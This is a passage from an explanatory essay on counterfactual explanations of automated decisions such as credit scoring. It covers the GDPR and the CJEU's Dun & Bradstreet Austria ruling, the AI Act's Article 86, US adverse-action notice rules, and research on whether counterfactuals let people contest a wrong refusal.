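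There is little direct evidence on counterfactuals from working professionals, and most of it predates 2025. Besides the work with the seven therapists and two radiologists, there are interviews by Naiseh and colleagues with 16 physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs, described in a 2024 review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*. The participants engaged with five types of explanation, including counterfactuals, and generally welcomed explanations but remained sceptical. *Show Me How* (2025), which added a chatbot to counterfactuals for non-experts, found signs of over-reliance among novices and more caution among informed users, but did not measure over-reliance directly.

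The classifier also fails more often in these tasks than in daily work. It was wrong in five of the therapists' eight cases and half of the pneumonia cases, so participants had good reason to stay alert. An operator whose classifier is wrong twice in 100 cases may stop reading the counterfactuals after a few weeks. Half-hour experiments can't detect this or show how people behave when they could harm a patient or lose their job by making a mistake.

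Time also matters more at work. The 18 extra seconds that participants spent on each case with counterfactuals would add half an hour to a day of 100 cases. A manager might respond by hiding the explanations or setting a faster pace.

A hospital could study these effects by recording which outputs its doctors accept over several months and comparing those outputs with later diagnoses. A bank could count how often its loan officers approved people who then defaulted, but not how often they rejected people who would have repaid.

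## What the law asks for and what a counterfactual can contest

Someone refused by a classifier may have a legal right to know why. In the EU, this right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. When a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, the person can express their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

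Lawyers long disagreed about whether this information had to explain the individual decision. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues concluded that a general overview of the system would be enough, so a counterfactual would exceed what the law required. That reading no longer holds after the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

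### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, referred to as CK in the judgment, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more, and lost in 2019.

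The firm had given CK a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court that later took up the case, this information suggested her credit standing was very good, the opposite of what the operator had been told. An expert advised that court to make the firm disclose CK's data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. CK would also need a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, to check the explanation. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

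The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of its result. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the firm believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access in such cases is therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

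### How close the judgment comes to requiring a counterfactual

In one sentence of the judgment, the Court came close to describing a counterfactual. It said that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, as in "With 5,000 less debt, you would have got the loan."

But the sentence only gives the Vienna court an option, and the formal ruling at the end of the judgment doesn't mention variations. The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that such information "could in particular be appropriate", which sounds more like a recommendation.

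The judgment also doesn't specify which variation to describe. The invented lender could tell its applicant that owing 5 less, earning 10 more, or making a far larger change than necessary would have changed the decision, and all three statements would be true. A single counterfactual may also give too little information. An applicant who hears only about debt can't tell that the lender also used income, although the Court wants people to understand which of their data a firm used. A list of the data used, with a few counterfactuals, would probably come closer to what the Court asked for.

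The words "actually applied" seem to require something like faithfulness. A counterfactual generated for a substitute classifier describes a procedure that the lender didn't use. The Court similarly said that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the discrepancy between the two assessments of CK if the Vienna court confirmed it.

The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. A firm therefore can't avoid the right just by selling scores to the company that makes the final decision.

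### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when a system is used for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

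A counterfactual alone may not satisfy Article 86, because the main elements of the decision may include facts that the counterfactual leaves unchanged.

Under the AI Act's original timetable, this right was to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in *The National Law Review*, reports that amendments have since moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date may not have changed. But it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, and if the delay covers those rules too, the right may be of little use to a refused applicant before December 2027.

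### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

For decades, US lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Barocas and colleagues (2019) describe the notices that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require. A notice usually gives no more than four reasons, such as "length of employment" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender must disclose its actual reasons and can't leave out a principal one. It doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or how much that factor would have to change.

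The official interpretation of Regulation B suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. The two methods can give different answers. When the invented lender's refused applicant was compared with the average applicant earlier, the main reason was income. But if applicants who only just pass have an average income of 32 and an average debt of 6, the refused applicant loses 0.2 on income and 0.8 on debt compared with them, so the main reason is debt.

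Neither calculation involves finding the nearest approved case, and Barocas and colleagues say it isn't clear that lenders use either. A principal reason is meant to explain what counted against an applicant, whereas a counterfactual describes changes that would be enough to get a different result. A lender that sent only the nearest counterfactual could leave out income even if income was a principal reason, and so might break the rule.

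These duties come from statutes and a regulation. Regulators also publish guidance on applying them to complex models. That guidance is easier to withdraw, but the duty to give the actual reasons doesn't depend on it.

### Who chooses the counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues set three aims for an explanation: to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result. They argued that counterfactuals serve all three aims without revealing how the model works. Barocas and colleagues object that somebody has to choose which changes to show, and that this gives the decision maker a new kind of power over the person.

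Two counterfactuals can both be true even though only one helps an applicant contest a refusal. Suppose the invented lender's records are out of date and the applicant owes only 4, not 10. With the right figure, they would score 0.2 and get the loan. If the lender tells them "with a debt of 5, you would have been approved", they will notice the mistake at once, because they owe less than that. If it tells them "with an income of 40, you would have been approved", they have no reason to check the debt.

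A lender can also choose which outcome to explain. Suppose it approves loans at a high interest rate from a score of 0 and at a low rate from a score of 1. An applicant needs to repay 5 to qualify for the high rate and 10 to qualify for the low rate. Barocas and colleagues point out that a borrower who is told only how to get the high rate may think that no better rate is available, and that a lender could choose to explain whichever rate earns it the most.

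Their most serious example is discrimination. A search for easy changes may hide that a decision depended largely on race, and lead applicants to believe that the result was under their control. This can happen by accident, since recourse tools normally leave out race. A lender that manipulated its model to pass an audit could hide the role of race even more easily.

Even a well-meaning lender would need to know about a person's health, family and plans to tell which change is easiest for them. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their autonomy.

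Lenders could offer several different counterfactuals or let applicants try out changes themselves. Either would probably have exposed the wrong debt figure, but both also reveal more of the model, and two well-chosen counterfactuals are enough to reconstruct the invented lender's rule. A lender might therefore resist, although in the EU it can no longer decide on its own that a trade secret outweighs the applicant's right to an explanation. A regulator could also make lenders fix their distance measure in advance and use it for everyone. The measure would still suit some people badly, but a lender couldn't tailor it to steer a particular applicant away from an error.

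### Whether a counterfactual can show that a decision was wrong

How much an explanation helps someone contest a decision also depends on what happens after they complain. Wachter and colleagues describe four possibilities under the GDPR:

1. A person makes a new decision and ignores the classifier.
2. A person makes a new decision, taking into account the classifier's output, the objections or both.
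3. A person checks the data and the processing, and the classifier then decides again.
4. The classifier decides again without human involvement.

In the first case, the explanation has no practical effect on the new decision. In the fourth, the invented lender would refuse the applicant again unless its data or its model had changed. In the first two cases, the applicant also loses the protection of Article 22 because the new decision is no longer fully automated.

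Even a sympathetic reviewer needs evidence that the decision was wrong. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, thought counterfactuals were unlikely to provide enough information to contest a decision in court. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, objected that contestability had no formal definition.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) propose one in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, which won a best paper award at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society (Munich Center for Machine Learning, *Best Paper Award at AIES 2026 for Work on Algorithmic Contestability*, 2026). They distinguish someone seeking recourse, who accepts the refusal as correct and tries to change their situation, from someone contesting the refusal, who believes it was a mistake. On their main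 definition, a decision is mistaken if it differs from the one the person's true data and true probability of repayment would justify, given the lender's own risk threshold.

They illustrate the problem with the German credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for 38 more should help, so the model has probably made a mistake. But if the two requests deserve the same answer, the mistake could just as well be the hypothetical approval as the actual refusal.

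Freiesleben and colleagues prove this with a simple example. Each applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which is also their true probability of repaying, and the lender wants to approve those above 0.5. The lender's faulty model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves applicants between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.2 but would approve a very similar counterfactual at 0.26. Neither should get a loan, since their true chances of repaying are 20% and 26%. The counterfactual exposes a real error in the model at 0.26, but the refusal at 0.2 was correct.

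They conclude that a counterfactual can show at most that there is an error somewhere nearby, and only if similar cases deserve the same decision. That condition can't hold for every pair of similar applicants, because a long enough chain of such pairs would force a lender to approve everybody or nobody. Any lender with a threshold has to treat some nearly identical applicants differently, so a close counterfactual often shows only that the applicant was near the threshold.

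The loan example is also extreme. Freiesleben and colleagues picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual, and deliberately used a tree that had overfitted its training data. The tree was right on 68% of new cases, while approving everyone would have been right on about 70%. Still, their argument is about what a counterfactual can prove, and it doesn't depend on how common such cases are. A strange counterfactual can reasonably prompt a closer look at the decision without proving that the decision was wrong.

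### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. The first is disagreement between models that the lender had equally good reason to choose. Suppose it trains 40 such models, and 12 approve the applicant while 28 refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 12 models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person.

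Disagreement among the models is a good reason to review the case, but it doesn't show that the refusal was probably a mistake, since the 28 models that predict refusal may be right. Agreement among all 40 wouldn't prove much either, because they could share the same error.

The second kind is incorrect data. If the applicant can prove that they owe 4, not 10, and the model approves them at 4, a lender that trusts its model has to accept that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data the lender used and query the model with a limited number of alternative inputs.

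I think this proposal is the best defense of counterfactuals. A query with a corrected debt tests whether a change in the input would change the decision, as a counterfactual does, but the applicant chooses the change. A counterfactual from the lender can also help an applicant find the error, but only if it happens to involve the incorrect feature. The Court confirmed that people can already check their data under a separate part of Article 15, so an applicant could combine that check with a counterfactual.

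The third kind is evidence about something the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that more information never makes ideal decisions wrong more often on average, but the proof holds only if the lender's approval threshold is 50%. Suppose the threshold is 80% and each applicant in a group has an 85% chance of repaying. The lender approves them all and is wrong about 15% of them. If new evidence splits the group into equal halves with chances of 75% and 95%, the lender refuses the first half and is wrong about 40% of the whole group.

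The conclusion still holds if we weight errors by their cost. An 80% threshold makes sense when a default costs four times as much as turning away a good borrower. With those weights, the new evidence lowers the average cost per applicant from 0.6 to 0.475. A bigger difficulty is that applicants will submit only the evidence that helps them. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the right decision, and leave open who should provide and judge the evidence when the two sides don't.

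Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all three kinds of evidence. The case is strongest for incorrect data and for new evidence, which fits the right to express one's view. It is weaker for disagreement between models, which the Court didn't mention. Training and checking many models would also be expensive. They respond that it may be questionable whether a lender should automate decisions it can't help people contest.

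Freiesleben and colleagues also say that standard explanations alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. The Court suggested that describing a variation could be enough, but it was deciding what a person needs in order to understand a decision before contesting it, while they were asking what would show that the decision was wrong. A lender could therefore give CK a lawful counterfactual and still leave her without the evidence to overturn the refusal. The explanation might also discourage her from trying, since explanations reduced people's intention to appeal in the Dublin experiment on court decisions.
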